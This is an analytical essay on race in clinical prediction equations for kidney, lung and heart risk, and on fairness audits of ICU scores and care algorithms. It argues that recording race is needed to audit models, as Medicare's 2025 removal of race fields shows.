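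The new equation also affected far more people than those who need a transplant. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites an estimate that 26.9 million American adults have chronic kidney disease under the 2021 equation, down from 29.6 million under the old one. More Black adults have the diagnosis under the new equation, but fewer adults of other races do. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023), which argues for keeping race, cites a projection that 5.51 million adults who are not Black would lose their diagnosis. Losing a wrong diagnosis is harmless, but the errors that Inker and colleagues reported for this group suggest that some of these people do have reduced kidney function.

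Doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to choose drugs and doses. If it is too low, a patient may get too little of a drug or be refused it, and if it is too high, the drug can build up to a harmful level. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide move to race-free estimates for these decisions too. With the race-free creatinine equation, Black patients would be mainly at risk of undertreatment and other patients mainly at risk of overdosing.

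### Giving back lost waiting time

In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant list, forbade hospitals to use race in the kidney function estimates they submit. The rule had little immediate effect. OPTN reported that hospitals added 6,629 Black candidates to the list in the next six months, compared with 6,605 before the change, and that the number of transplants also changed little. The rule also did not help people already on the list who had joined it late because of the old equation.

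A second rule, in force since January 2023, restores the waiting time those people lost. Hospitals must search every Black candidate's old blood tests for the date when a race-free estimate would have qualified them. Suppose a woman's waiting time began in March 2021, but a blood test from June 2019 gives a race-free estimate of 20. The network then adds 21 months to her waiting time. This can move her far up the list, because waiting time largely determines who gets the next suitable kidney.

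By June 2025, 21,119 Black candidates had been credited with extra waiting time, according to Lapid's Reuters report on the latest study. The median gain was 1.7 years, which is substantial when the average wait is three to five years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) adds that 7,484 of these candidates had received a transplant.

Many of those 7,484 would have received a kidney anyway, so the number does not measure the programme's effect. The study's better evidence is a comparison of transplant rates before and after January 2023 among 181,314 candidates, a total given by HealthDay (2026). The rate for Black candidates rose immediately by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings and then levelled off. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the kidney specialist Pranav Garimella says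 the rate levelled off because the policy gave back waiting time only once. After hospitals have restored time to people already on the list, the remaining obstacle is getting onto it, which depends on money, insurance and referral by a doctor.

The study found no significant change in the rate for other candidates, and Garimella and others conclude that the programme took nothing from them. That conclusion is too strong, because crediting patients with extra waiting time does not create more kidneys. A kidney that goes to a credited patient would otherwise have gone to someone else. Black patients make up about 30% of the list. If their gain of 5.3 per 1,000 came entirely from the other 70%, those candidates would lose about 2.3 per 1,000, and the general rise in transplants over the same years could easily hide a loss of that size. The better defence of the programme is that the credited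 patients should already have been ahead in the line.

Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any extra time. Some did not qualify, for instance because nobody had diagnosed their disease before their kidneys failed. Others probably qualified but could not prove it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients whom one hospital had identified as eligible. Sixty-one had already left the list, received a kidney or died. Of the remaining 213 patients, 109 received extra time and 104 did not because the hospital could not find their old laboratory results.

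Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado found that the share of candidates with extra time also varied between hospitals. In *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026), Schold suggests that some hospitals were better at finding old tests and that patients with better access to care had more tests to find. The programme therefore probably helped Black patients who had rarely seen a doctor the least, although they may have lost the most time for other reasons.

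The programme could find the people whom the old equation had delayed only because hospitals had recorded their race. If hospitals had deleted the race field when they dropped the race factor, they could have prevented new errors but could not have corrected the earlier ones. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes recorded race as the first criterion for eligibility. Hospitals consider candidates registered as Black or African American and do not search the records of those registered as White. They would therefore miss a Black candidate whom a clerk had entered as White, so a committee of the transplant network proposed in 2025 that every hospital have a written procedure for confirming race.

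The researchers who measured the programme's effect relied on the same data field. According to Lapid, they warned that recent efforts to stop collecting race and ethnicity in the US Renal Data System, the national register of kidney failure, would make such inequities harder to detect and correct.

### What counts as normal lungs

A lung function test measures how much air a person can breathe out in one second and in a whole breath. A low result may mean disease, or that the patient is short or old. Doctors therefore compare it with a reference value, the amount they would expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. They usually call a result abnormal if it is lower than the results of 95% of such people.

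Until recently, the amount of air a patient was expected to breathe out also depended on race. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international group, published reference equations with separate values for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people. The values for Black people were lower, so a Black patient could breathe out less air than a White patient of the same height and still count as healthy. In 2022 the group published a single set of values for everybody, calculated by giving the four groups equal weight. The main American and European lung societies now recommend this set for all patients.

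The choice between the two depends on why Black Americans have smaller measured lung volumes on average. If the cause is a harmless difference in build, comparing them with White people labels healthy lungs as diseased. If the cause is polluted air, dangerous work or childhood poverty, a lower reference value makes damage look normal. Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that a single equation does not avoid this question, because any average of the groups implies an answer. They calculate the implied answer as

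$$\phi=\frac{\text{new reference}-\text{old Black reference}}{\text{old White reference}-\text{old Black reference}}$$

Suppose the old equations predicted 3.5 litres for a White man and 3.0 litres for a Black man of the same age and height. The right reference for the Black man would be 3.5 litres ($\phi = 1$) if harmful exposures explained the whole gap, and 3.0 litres ($\phi = 0$) if they explained none of it. Using national survey data on 9,878 adults, 2,089 of them Black, Adibi and Sadatsafavi found in May 2026 that the new equation behaves as if 62% of the Black–White gap came from harmful exposures. In this example, it would predict 3.31 litres for both men.

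If the Black man breathes out 2.45 litres, the change of equation lowers his result from 82% of the expected amount to 74%. For a White man who breathes out 2.7 litres, it raises the result from 77% to 82%. With a cut-off of 80%, the Black man's result would fall below it and the White man's would rise above it, so both diagnoses would change.

The 62% is where the average of the four groups falls between the Black and White values, and was not chosen using evidence about pollution or poverty. For Asian adults, the same calculation gives 39%. Adibi and Sadatsafavi compare these figures with an earlier estimate, from a study that Adibi led, that social conditions account for 26.3% of the Black–White gap and 6.6% of the Asian–White gap. By that estimate, the reference in the example should be 3.13 litres for the Black man, and the new equation overcorrects. But 26.3% may well be too low, because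 a survey of adults captures only some of the exposures that matter and cannot fully reconstruct the air that people breathed as children. The true share is unknown, and both the old equation's 0% and the new one's 62% are guesses.

The usual way to test a model does not help much here, because doctors use the equation to estimate how well a sick person's lungs would work if they were healthy, which nobody can observe. Some researchers have instead checked how well the resulting scores predict illness or death, but Adibi and Sadatsafavi show why this can mislead. For deaths within ten years, the AUC was 0.60 with the race-specific equation and 0.64 with the new one. It was 0.79 with a deliberately absurd equation that used the same healthy value for everyone, regardless of age, sex or height. Older people can breathe out less air and die sooner, so a score that is not adjusted for age predicts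 death better but is of little use for judging the health of the lungs.

Burney and Hooper showed in 2012 that Black and White people with the same measured lung volume have about the same risk of death. If Black people's lower average volumes were harmless, their risk should be lower than that of White people with the same volume. The finding supports using one standard for both groups when doctors predict how a patient will fare.

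*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* concludes from one hospital's data that the race-neutral equation labels patients accurately. Black patients whose results changed from normal to abnormal under that equation later lost lung function at a rate similar to that of Black patients whose results were abnormal under both equations. White patients whose results changed from abnormal to normal resembled White patients whose results were normal under both. Similar rates of decline are weaker evidence than a difference in symptoms or survival, because damaged lungs can still decline at an ordinary rate.

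### Diagnosis, payments, jobs and surgery

Changing the lung function equation reclassifies many patients' results as normal or abnormal. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* examined tests from a safety-net setting, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. For the volume of a whole breath, 16.0% of Black patients' tests changed from normal to abnormal and none changed the other way. Among White patients, 12.1% changed from abnormal to normal. The old equations used White reference values for Hispanic patients, and 8% of their tests also moved towards normal. In another group of patients, *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the number of Black people with apparently restricted lungs rose by nearly 40%.

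A worse score helps a patient in some decisions and harms them in others. The table lists the main estimates that Horsfall and colleagues collected.

| Decision | Estimated effect of the race-free equation | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disability payments | Eligibility doubles among Black adults and falls by 25% among White adults | Modelling |
| Lung transplant | Waits become 4.3 days shorter for Black and Asian candidates and 1.1 days longer for White and Hispanic candidates | Modelling |
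| Firefighting and similar jobs | More Black adults and fewer White adults fail the lung test | Modelling |
| Lung cancer surgery | Surgeons' referrals of Black patients fall from 79% to 53% | Hypothetical cases |

Race adjustment in lung tests hid disease in Black patients. Removing it helps them when they have to be ill enough to qualify for something, such as disability payments, but hurts them when they have to be fit enough, such as for a job. No single reference value can favour them in both cases. US regulators recognised the problem with jobs in 1978, when the federal safety rule for workers exposed to cotton dust required race adjustment to prevent employers from using lung tests to turn away Black applicants.

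The surgical estimate is the most worrying, because untreated lung cancer is usually fatal. Before removing part of a lung, a surgeon needs to know how much breathing capacity will be left. If the old equation overstated Black patients' capacity, some of the 79% would have faced more danger than their surgeons realised. But if the new equation understates it, surgeons will deny some patients an operation that could save them. The surgeons in this study judged hypothetical patients, so the fall of 26 percentage points may not occur in practice. A hospital could find out by following both the patients its surgeons operate on and those they turn down.

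Adibi and Sadatsafavi consider the new equation suitable for clinical care but not necessarily for jobs and insurance. The old equations compared people with the average for their own racial group, so healthy Black and White people received the same scores on average. The new equation removes race from the reference value, so average scores now differ by race. An employer who uses those scores will therefore reject more Black applicants.

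Building the single equation also required race data, because its developers had to know each participant's group to give the four groups equal weight. Some of those labels were poor because researchers at certain sites had assigned one racial category to every participant. All the data on Black people came from the United States. The developers say that the exact weights make little difference to the results.

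### Heart risk without race

The PREVENT equations of 2023 replaced an American calculator that had separate formulas for Black and White people. PREVENT estimates the risk of heart attack and stroke, as the old calculator did, and adds heart failure. It uses age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes, smoking, current medication and estimated kidney filtration rate. According to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, doctors can add a measure of blood sugar, a urine test for kidney damage and an index of social deprivation. The index depends on the patient's postal code, so it may partly stand in for race, like the neighbourhood data in the heart failure models.

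Because PREVENT's estimates are 40 to 50% lower, a person needs a risk of about 8 to 10% under the old equations to reach the 5% at which the new guideline recommends starting a statin. For people slightly above the old threshold of 7.5%, the advice has therefore changed from recommending a statin to letting doctors consider one. Counts of people whose treatment changed provide little information about race, because the recalculated risks and new thresholds affect every group.

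The accuracy of the new risks in each group is more informative. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, compared predictions with later illness in 361,778 patients of Sutter Health, a large health system in northern California. They divided each group into ten bands of predicted risk and fitted a line to the observed risks. The slope of this line is simpler to interpret than the calibration slope defined earlier. A slope below 1 means the equations overstate risk, and one above 1 means they understate it.

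| Group | All cardiovascular disease | Heart attack, stroke and related disease |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| Black | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| Hispanic | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Asian (all) | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Asian Indian | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Chinese | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Filipino | 0.77 | 0.71 |

For cardiovascular disease as a whole, the equations understated risk by about the same amount in Black and White patients. For the narrower outcome that guides statin treatment, they understated it more in Black patients, though the confidence interval for the slope in Black patients (1.10 to 1.33) overlaps slightly with the one for White patients. The 22,386 patients with no known race had the lowest slope of any broad group for cardiovascular disease as a whole, at 0.71. They also had the shortest follow-up, so their doctors may have missed some later illness.

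These errors matter less for treatment than they may appear to. If the slope applies at the threshold, a Filipino patient with a predicted risk of 5% has a real risk of about 3.6%, and a Black patient with the same prediction has a real risk of about 6%. Both are above 3%, the level at which the benefits of statins exceed the harms in trials. The patients most likely to lose are Black patients with predictions just below 3%, whose real risk is probably above it, and Chinese and Filipino patients with predictions just above 3%, whose real risk is probably below it. Each loses little because they are all close to the break-even point, in line with the calculations in the previous section.

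A race term for Asian patients would not solve the problem. Multiplying every Asian patient's prediction by 0.84 would correct the group's average but make predictions worse for Asian Indian patients, for whom the equations are already accurate. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente in southern California, PREVENT was well calibrated overall for Asian people and for Pacific Islanders, but its performance also varied among the Asian groups.

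Broad categories work badly because disease rates differ within them. After adjustment for age and sex, 2.6 of every 1,000 Chinese members developed cardiovascular disease each year, compared with 4.1 of every 1,000 Filipino members. Among Pacific Islanders, whom researchers often combine with Asians, the rate was 6.0, higher than the 5.2 among White members. Au and colleagues call for risk models tailored to these differences. However, about a quarter of the Asian members had not specified an ethnic group, so a model with finer categories could not assign them to one.

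Yan and colleagues also found that PREVENT outperformed the old calculator in every racial and ethnic group they examined. This is good evidence for switching to PREVENT, but it does not show that removing race improved the predictions. PREVENT's developers also used records of more than three million people, most of them more recent than those behind the old calculator, and added kidney function as an input. These improvements could have outweighed a loss from removing race, or there may have been no loss. As with UTICalc, finding out would require comparing two versions that differ only in whether they include race.

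The changes in kidney and lung estimates are easier to interpret than those for the heart because they come from how the equations handle race. Inker and colleagues deleted the race factor from the old kidney equation and tested the result separately from the refitted equation. The lung researchers built their single equation from the same measurements as the race-specific ones. For the heart, readers can't tell from the before-and-after comparison whether the change comes from the handling of race.

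Britain, by contrast, has kept ethnicity in QRISK, the calculator that the National Health Service uses for heart risk, alongside a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. QRISK's categories are finer than those of the old American calculator, with separate entries for Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi, Chinese, Black African and Black Caribbean patients. This avoids some of the errors that a single Asian category would cause. The developers could separate these groups because they had the records of millions of patients from general practices, many of which record ethnicity.

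Horsfall and colleagues report doubts about how well QRISK's results carry over between practices, which differ in their patients and in how completely they record illness. Comparing QRISK with PREVENT cannot settle whether ethnicity belongs in the formula, because the two calculators use different inputs, predict somewhat different outcomes and serve populations with different histories of migration. A British team could test this directly by refitting QRISK without ethnicity, identifying which patients move across the treatment threshold, and checking whether their later illness justified the move.

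## Audits, and the argument for recording race at every admission

A British team could run that test on QRISK because many general practices record ethnicity. A hospital that doesn't record it can't check whether a model predicts poorly for a particular ethnic group. Such errors are also hard to detect in the overall results. Suppose a group makes up 5% of patients, has the same predicted risk as everyone else, and has 50% more deaths than the model predicts. If the model is accurate for everyone else, total deaths exceed the prediction by only 2.5%, which most hospitals would attribute to chance.

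The strongest argument for recording race is that it lets hospitals audit their models by race. Doctors who prefer race-blind models arguably need the data more than their opponents do, because such a model's errors in different groups can cancel out when all patients are counted together.

### The Rotterdam proposal

In *Algorithmic fairness audits in intensive care medicine* (2022), van de Sande, van Bommel and three colleagues in the intensive-care department at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam turn this argument into a procedure. The current standard is for developers to test a model on all patients together. The paper proposes a fairness audit after that test and before any doctor uses the model at the bedside.

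Doctors, patients, data-protection authorities, ethics boards and journal editors would first agree on the attributes for which every model must be fair. Age, gender and ethnicity are the obvious candidates. Hospitals worldwide would then record those attributes routinely and uniformly, which would require them to define the ethnic groups, train staff and standardise their forms. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest collecting the information at ordinary check-ups in primary care and linking it to hospital records, under strict terms of use. That suits intensive care, where many patients arrive unconscious and cannot provide the information themselves.

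The next step is to choose the measures. Van de Sande and colleagues want at least AUC and calibration for each group, and would add others, such as false-negative rates, depending on the clinical problem. The last step is a "go/no-go" decision. If the audit raises concerns about a group, the developers should consider retraining or recalibrating the model before it goes any further.

The proposal sets no threshold at which a model fails. This is a gap because a model that is calibrated in every group will usually have unequal error rates, as Kleinberg and colleagues proved. Two hospitals could audit the same model on the same patients and reach opposite decisions, one by comparing calibration and the other by comparing false negatives. A hospital would have to choose its measure, and the largest difference between groups it will accept, before it sees the results.

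Van de Sande and colleagues would start auditing by age and gender now rather than wait for the full data, since nearly every intensive-care unit records both. Most units outside the United States lack ethnicity and socioeconomic information, and European data-protection law makes collecting ethnicity harder. Researchers elsewhere therefore rely heavily on American databases, often from a single hospital. In the two largest, 18,719 of 189,415 patients were African American, just under 10%. An audit on patients in these databases cannot show how a model performs for people of Turkish or Surinamese descent in Rotterdam, groups that the American categories do not distinguish.

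Recording ethnicity for only some patients would shrink these groups further. It would also make them unrepresentative if the patients recorded differ from the rest, for example because they were well enough to answer. Both problems are reasons to ask every patient's ethnicity. The same reasoning favours uniform categories, which let hospitals pool their data on small groups.

### What audits have found

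Intensive-care units use severity scores to estimate how likely a patient is to die in hospital. Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, audited three scores on about 167,000 US admissions. They tested APACHE IVa on records from 208 hospitals, OASIS on records from one Boston hospital, and SOFA on both sets. None of the scores takes race as an input.

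AUC differed little between the groups and showed no consistent pattern, but calibration differed consistently. The table gives the ratio of observed to predicted deaths for the two scores that predict a risk. Both scores predicted too many deaths overall, so the last two columns show the miscalibration that would remain if a hospital rescaled every prediction to make total predicted deaths equal total observed deaths.

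| Group | APACHE IVa | OASIS | APACHE IVa, rescaled | OASIS, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.76 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Black | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Hispanic | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Asian | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.20 |

Most of the error in APACHE IVa is common to all groups, and rescaling removes it, leaving an overestimate of about 12% for Black patients. Rescaling OASIS corrects the predictions for White patients, but Asian patients, whose risk the original score had estimated fairly well, then die 20% more often than predicted. A hospital that didn't record ethnicity would see only that its total predicted and observed deaths now matched.

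Overestimating a patient's risk of death can lead to avoidable deaths when equipment is scarce. During the COVID-19 pandemic, guidelines from New York and Michigan used a SOFA score of 12 as a possible cut-off for admitting patients to intensive care or keeping them there. Guidelines also told doctors to reconsider treatment if a patient's score stayed between 8 and 11. Sarkar and colleagues found that across several ranges of the score, Black patients died less often than White and Asian patients in the same range. A doctor who follows such a rule could stop treating a Black patient too early.

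The audit does not explain the error, but Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the scores use the same healthy baseline for everyone, so a patient whose blood tests are always slightly abnormal appears sicker than they are. Creatinine is a plausible example. SOFA counts a high level as kidney failure, and in the studies behind the old kidney equation, Black participants had higher creatinine than others with the same kidney function. Sarkar and colleagues warn that simply adding a race adjustment might widen disparities in care.

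Both databases had contained ethnicity for years before this audit. The Boston records date from 2001 to 2012 and the others from 2014 and 2015, yet Sarkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had examined the scores for ethnic bias. Recording race makes an audit possible but does not ensure that anyone does one, so a rule that requires only recording could produce a great deal of sensitive data and lead to few corrections.

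Retraining, the Rotterdam group's first remedy, may not work either. In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) audited a machine-learning model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Dozens of research teams have reused the model, which was trained on records from the same Boston hospital. It ranked Black patients' risks less accurately than White patients', both there and in 6,407 stays at Stanford. When the team retrained it on the Stanford data, the gap grew, although the average predicted risk was closer to the actual death rate for Black patients than for any other group. This result is uncertain because the Stanford data included only 354 stays by Black patients, about 33 of which ended in death, and the team had to divide them between training and testing.

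The best-known audit, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined the care-management algorithm that predicted medical costs. It used the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients with the top 3% of scores for extra help. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and the researchers could compare the groups only because the hospital had separately recorded patients' self-reported race.

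Obermeyer and colleagues compared each patient's score with signs of illness, including the number of chronic conditions, blood pressure and blood sugar. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, and their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection to measure the effect on who got help. They replaced the White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

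A hospital that only counted patients by race might have missed the problem and concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients, who made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected. Auditors who checked AUC and calibration in each group, the Rotterdam group's minimum, would probably have missed it too if they had compared predictions with costs, the outcome the model was built to predict. The audit found the problem because it used both recorded race and a measure of illness that the algorithm had not been trained on.

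Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to repair the algorithm without putting race in the formula. When they changed it to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. For this algorithm, the best policy was to record race and use it to find the fault, but leave it out of the model.

### Why deleting the field does not make a model blind

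Audits matter more because a model can distinguish racial groups even without a race field. *Reading Race* (2021) tested this on medical images. The researchers trained neural networks on chest X-rays labelled with each patient's recorded race, and the networks learned to predict race with high accuracy, including on X-rays from other hospitals. Similar networks succeeded with mammograms, chest CT scans and X-rays of limbs and the neck.

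Those networks had been trained to predict race. The more important experiment used networks trained for other tasks, one to detect disease and another to recognise whether two X-rays came from the same patient. A network converts an image into a long list of numbers before it gives an answer, and researchers can test whether a simple classifier can predict race from those numbers. For the network trained to recognise patients, the AUC for race was between 0.83 and 0.90, so it had picked up information about race without being trained to predict it.

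A network that detects pneumonia could carry this information without using it, and give the same answer for a Black and a White patient with equally diseased lungs. To find out whether it uses the information, auditors would have to compare its errors in each group, which requires recorded race. Van de Sande and colleagues cite one such audit, which found that an algorithm consistently missed disease on the chest X-rays of Black and female patients.

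Race can enter a model in other ways too. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026), in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, analyse four:

- An input already contains a race correction.
- The model takes race as an explicit input.
- The model infers race from other inputs.
- Developers fit a separate model for each racial group.

They conclude that removal, the intuitive remedy, does not eliminate bias in any of the four scenarios, often because old data preserve the effects of that bias. Because they analyze scenarios, they show how removal can fail but not how often it does.

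Old kidney results illustrate the first case. Suppose a hospital trained a model in 2019 on estimates from the equation with the race factor. A Black patient whose estimate was 50 before the factor was applied appears in the training data as 58. The hospital then drops the factor, and a later Black patient with the same kidney function is entered as 50. The model scores the later patient as sicker. To retrain the model, the hospital must divide the old estimates by 1.159, but only for patients it had recorded as Black. If it has deleted the race field, it cannot tell which estimates to divide and must recalculate all of them from the original creatinine results, provided it kept those.

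In the second case, developers could delete the race field and refit the model, but any label bias would remain. In the fourth, they could merge the separate models into one, but the largest group would then dominate its predictions. In each case, somebody has to compare predictions with outcomes by race to find out whether the fix worked.

### When Medicare stopped asking

The United States lost an established source of race data in 2025, when the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) removed questions about race, ethnicity and country of origin or ancestry from a form for patients with kidney failure. Treatment centres complete the form when a patient starts dialysis or receives a transplant. CMS runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, which also covers most people with kidney failure, whatever their age. CMS's *Reference Guide* (2025) lists all three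 fields among those removed that year, and a CMS notice (2025) dates the change to 16 July.

In May, William Parham of CMS had asked the White House budget office to approve the removal as a "non-substantive" change, citing two executive orders, one on gender and one against diversity programmes. His memo, *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025), also states that the edits would not affect the official estimate of the form's burden. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's response when journalists asked about the removal. It called the removed questions "unnecessary regulatory burdens", according to Talking Points Memo's *The Trump Admin’s War on Data Is Compromising Major Health Advancements*. The form still has optional questions about housing, transport, food and money.

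CMS also removed race and ethnicity from its model enrolment form for Medicare's private health and drug plans. During the changeover, some applicants still used the old form and answered the questions. CMS told the plans in its *January 2026 Enrollment Form Changes FAQ* to submit those answers as "form left blank" or "I choose not to answer". Analysts who later study these records will not be able to tell people who refused to state their race from people whose answers the plan discarded.

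Kidney specialists objected to the removal of race and ethnicity questions from Form CMS-2728. In August 2025, the National Kidney Foundation, American Society of Nephrology and American Nephrology Nurses Association's *Request to Reinstate Race and Ethnicity Data Collection* listed disparities found in the form's data. Black Americans were nearly four times as likely as White Americans to develop kidney failure. In 2022, Black and Hispanic patients under 65 were less likely to start dialysis at home, join the transplant list or receive a kidney, whatever their insurance. The questions were still missing on 30 December, according to the American Nephrology Nurses Association's *Request to Reinstate Race and Ethnicity Fields on Form CMS-2728* (2025).

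The register will lose this information quickly, because many dialysis patients are new. In 2010, about a third had been in kidney failure for less than a year, and about half for less than two. If that is still roughly true, about half of patients will have no race recorded on this form by summer 2027. CMS could restore the questions without rebuilding its system, since the database has not changed, according to its notice, but it would have to go back to the patients who registered in the meantime.

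The loss also affects how Medicare judges dialysis centres. Medicare publishes each centre's ratio of observed to expected deaths, and the formula for expected deaths has included race and ethnicity. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) described a simulation in which a team led by Kalli Koukounas Green calculated the ratings of 6,895 centres from 2017 to 2020 data, both with and without race and ethnicity.

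The patients, deaths and care were the same in both calculations, but 27% of the centres with the highest shares of Black patients moved into a better category. Nearly 22% of the centres with the most socially disadvantaged patients also moved into a better category, while about 15% of those with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one.

The change goes in this direction because Black dialysis patients in the United States live longer on average than other dialysis patients. Suppose that 14% of Black patients and 19% of others die each year, and that 36% of all patients are Black. A centre treats 80 Black patients and 20 others, and 16 of the 100 die. A formula with race predicts 80 × 14% + 20 × 19% = 15 deaths, so the ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 1.07, which is worse than average. A formula without race applies the national rate of 17.2% to everybody, which gives 17.2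 predicted deaths and a ratio of 0.93, better than average. For a centre with 10 Black patients, 90 others and 18 deaths, removing race raises the ratio from 0.97 to 1.05.

Real dialysis centres show the same pattern. In *Risk Adjustment and the Assessment of Disparities in Dialysis Mortality Outcomes*, Kalbfleisch, Wolfe and colleagues analysed 5,920 centres in 2010. In the tenth with the highest share of Black patients, the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.93 without race in the formula and 1.06 with it. The formula with race lowered the number of deaths expected among Black patients, but with race included, centres with many Black patients also had higher mortality than expected among their other patients.

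The formula estimates the effect of race only by comparing patients at the same centre. If it compared Black patients across the country with everyone else, and many Black patients attended centres with poor care, the estimated effect of race would include the effect of that care. The formula would then predict more deaths at those centres, and deaths caused by poor care would count as expected.

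Critics of race adjustment may still find the new rating fairer. In the simulation, the gap between centres with many disadvantaged patients and the rest nearly disappeared. Those centres may have had bad ratings because their patients were poor, not because their care was bad. In 2010, patients at the centres with the highest shares of Black patients lived in postal areas where the median income was about $11,000 lower than in the areas where other centres' patients lived. Bad ratings can drive away referrals, and Medicare has tied payments to other measures of dialysis care. Regenstrief's *CMS payment model penalizes facilities treating poor patients* describes one payment scheme whose penalties for dialysis centres could rise to 10%.

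The critics could also question why Black patients survive longer on dialysis. Kalbfleisch and colleagues mention genes, nutrition and better health at the start of treatment, but say the reasons are not entirely clear. Unequal access to transplants could contribute. If healthy Black patients wait longer for a kidney, more of them remain on dialysis, which lowers the group's death rate. The race term would then set a stricter standard for Black patients' dialysis care because of an injustice in access to transplants.

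These are good reasons to doubt that the old rating measured only the quality of care, but they don't show that the new one is accurate. A patient choosing the centre in the example would read that it performs better than average, although more of its patients die than expected from the survival of similar patients elsewhere. If poverty explains the excess deaths, Medicare could adjust for poverty or give those centres more money. When Kalbfleisch and colleagues adjusted for the socioeconomic status of patients' postal areas, the results for race barely changed. The Brown team had no independent measure of good care, so its simulation cannot show which rating is more accurate.

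The practical effect may also be smaller than one would expect from the 27% figure. Medicare has not announced how it will calculate the ratio in future. Patients also see a star rating that combines several measures, and CMS's *Dialysis Facility Quality of Patient Care Star Rating TEP Summary Report* (2026) lists mortality as one of four measures in one of four domains. If the domains count equally, and so do the measures within that domain, mortality contributes a sixteenth of the score.

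By deleting the question about race from the form, Medicare took race out of the formula but also lost the means to check how Black patients fared at each centre. It could have kept the question and removed race only from the formula, then published the new ratio while continuing that check.

### How many patients an audit needs

An opponent of universal recording can accept all of this and still object that an audit doesn't need every patient's race, just as pollsters can estimate a country's opinions from a thousand answers. On this view, a hospital could record race only for patients who volunteer it.

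The difficulty is that the precision of an audit depends mainly on the number of patients in the group who have the outcome. For an uncommon outcome such as death, the 95% margin of error in the ratio of observed to expected deaths is roughly

$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{D}}$$

where $D$ is the number of deaths in the group. The table applies this to a group that makes up 5% of admissions and in which 10% of patients die.

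| Deaths in the group | Margin of error | Patients needed from the group | Admissions needed if all are recorded | Admissions needed if one in five volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±39% | 250 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 100 | ±20% | 1,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 400 | ±10% | 4,000 | 80,000 | 400,000 |

An intensive-care unit with 2,000 admissions a year would need ten years to reach 100 deaths in this group if it recorded every patient's race, and fifty years if it relied on patients to volunteer it. By then it would have replaced the model several times. Ten such units could reach 100 deaths in one year by pooling complete records, if they used the same categories.

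Statisticians' advice on testing prediction models suggests that 100 patients with the outcome is a low target. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommended at least 100 and ideally 200 or more. Later simulations in *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that even 200 can be too few to measure calibration precisely, and one worked example needed 531. These figures are for a single test of a model, so an audit needs that many in every group it examines, and more if it separates men from women within each group.

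*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows that calibration curves are unreliable when there are too few patients. The paper assumes that a model's predictions of deterioration in COVID-19 patients are exactly right, then plots calibration curves for 100 random samples of 100 patients, each with about 43 outcomes. The curves varied widely around the correct line, so a hospital with one such sample could easily reject a good model or accept a bad one.

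The number of patients an audit needs also depends on the size of the error. In the audit by Sarkar and colleagues, the APACHE IVa ratio was about 12% lower for Black patients than for White patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, an audit needs about 500 deaths among Black patients, or about 6,000 Black patients at the death rates in that study. Obermeyer and colleagues found a much larger bias, and about 6,000 Black patients from one hospital were more than enough to reveal it.

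Recruiting more volunteers would make an audit more precise, but would not remove the bias if volunteers differ from other patients. Suppose 1,000 patients from one ethnic group are in intensive care. Of these, 700 can state their ethnicity, and the other 300 are too ill to answer and have no relative present. The model predicts 42 deaths among the 700, and 42 occur. It predicts 60 among the 300, and 90 occur. An audit of the 700 would find that the model predicted the right number of deaths, although deaths in the whole group are 29% higher than predicted.

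A hospital could avoid this bias by sampling patients at random and asking relatives and family doctors for any missing answers. For a large group and a common outcome, a national sample of this kind could replace universal recording, and fewer people would have to disclose their ethnicity. The sampling would have to be repeated for new models and other outcomes, whereas ethnicity recorded once at registration can be used in every audit.

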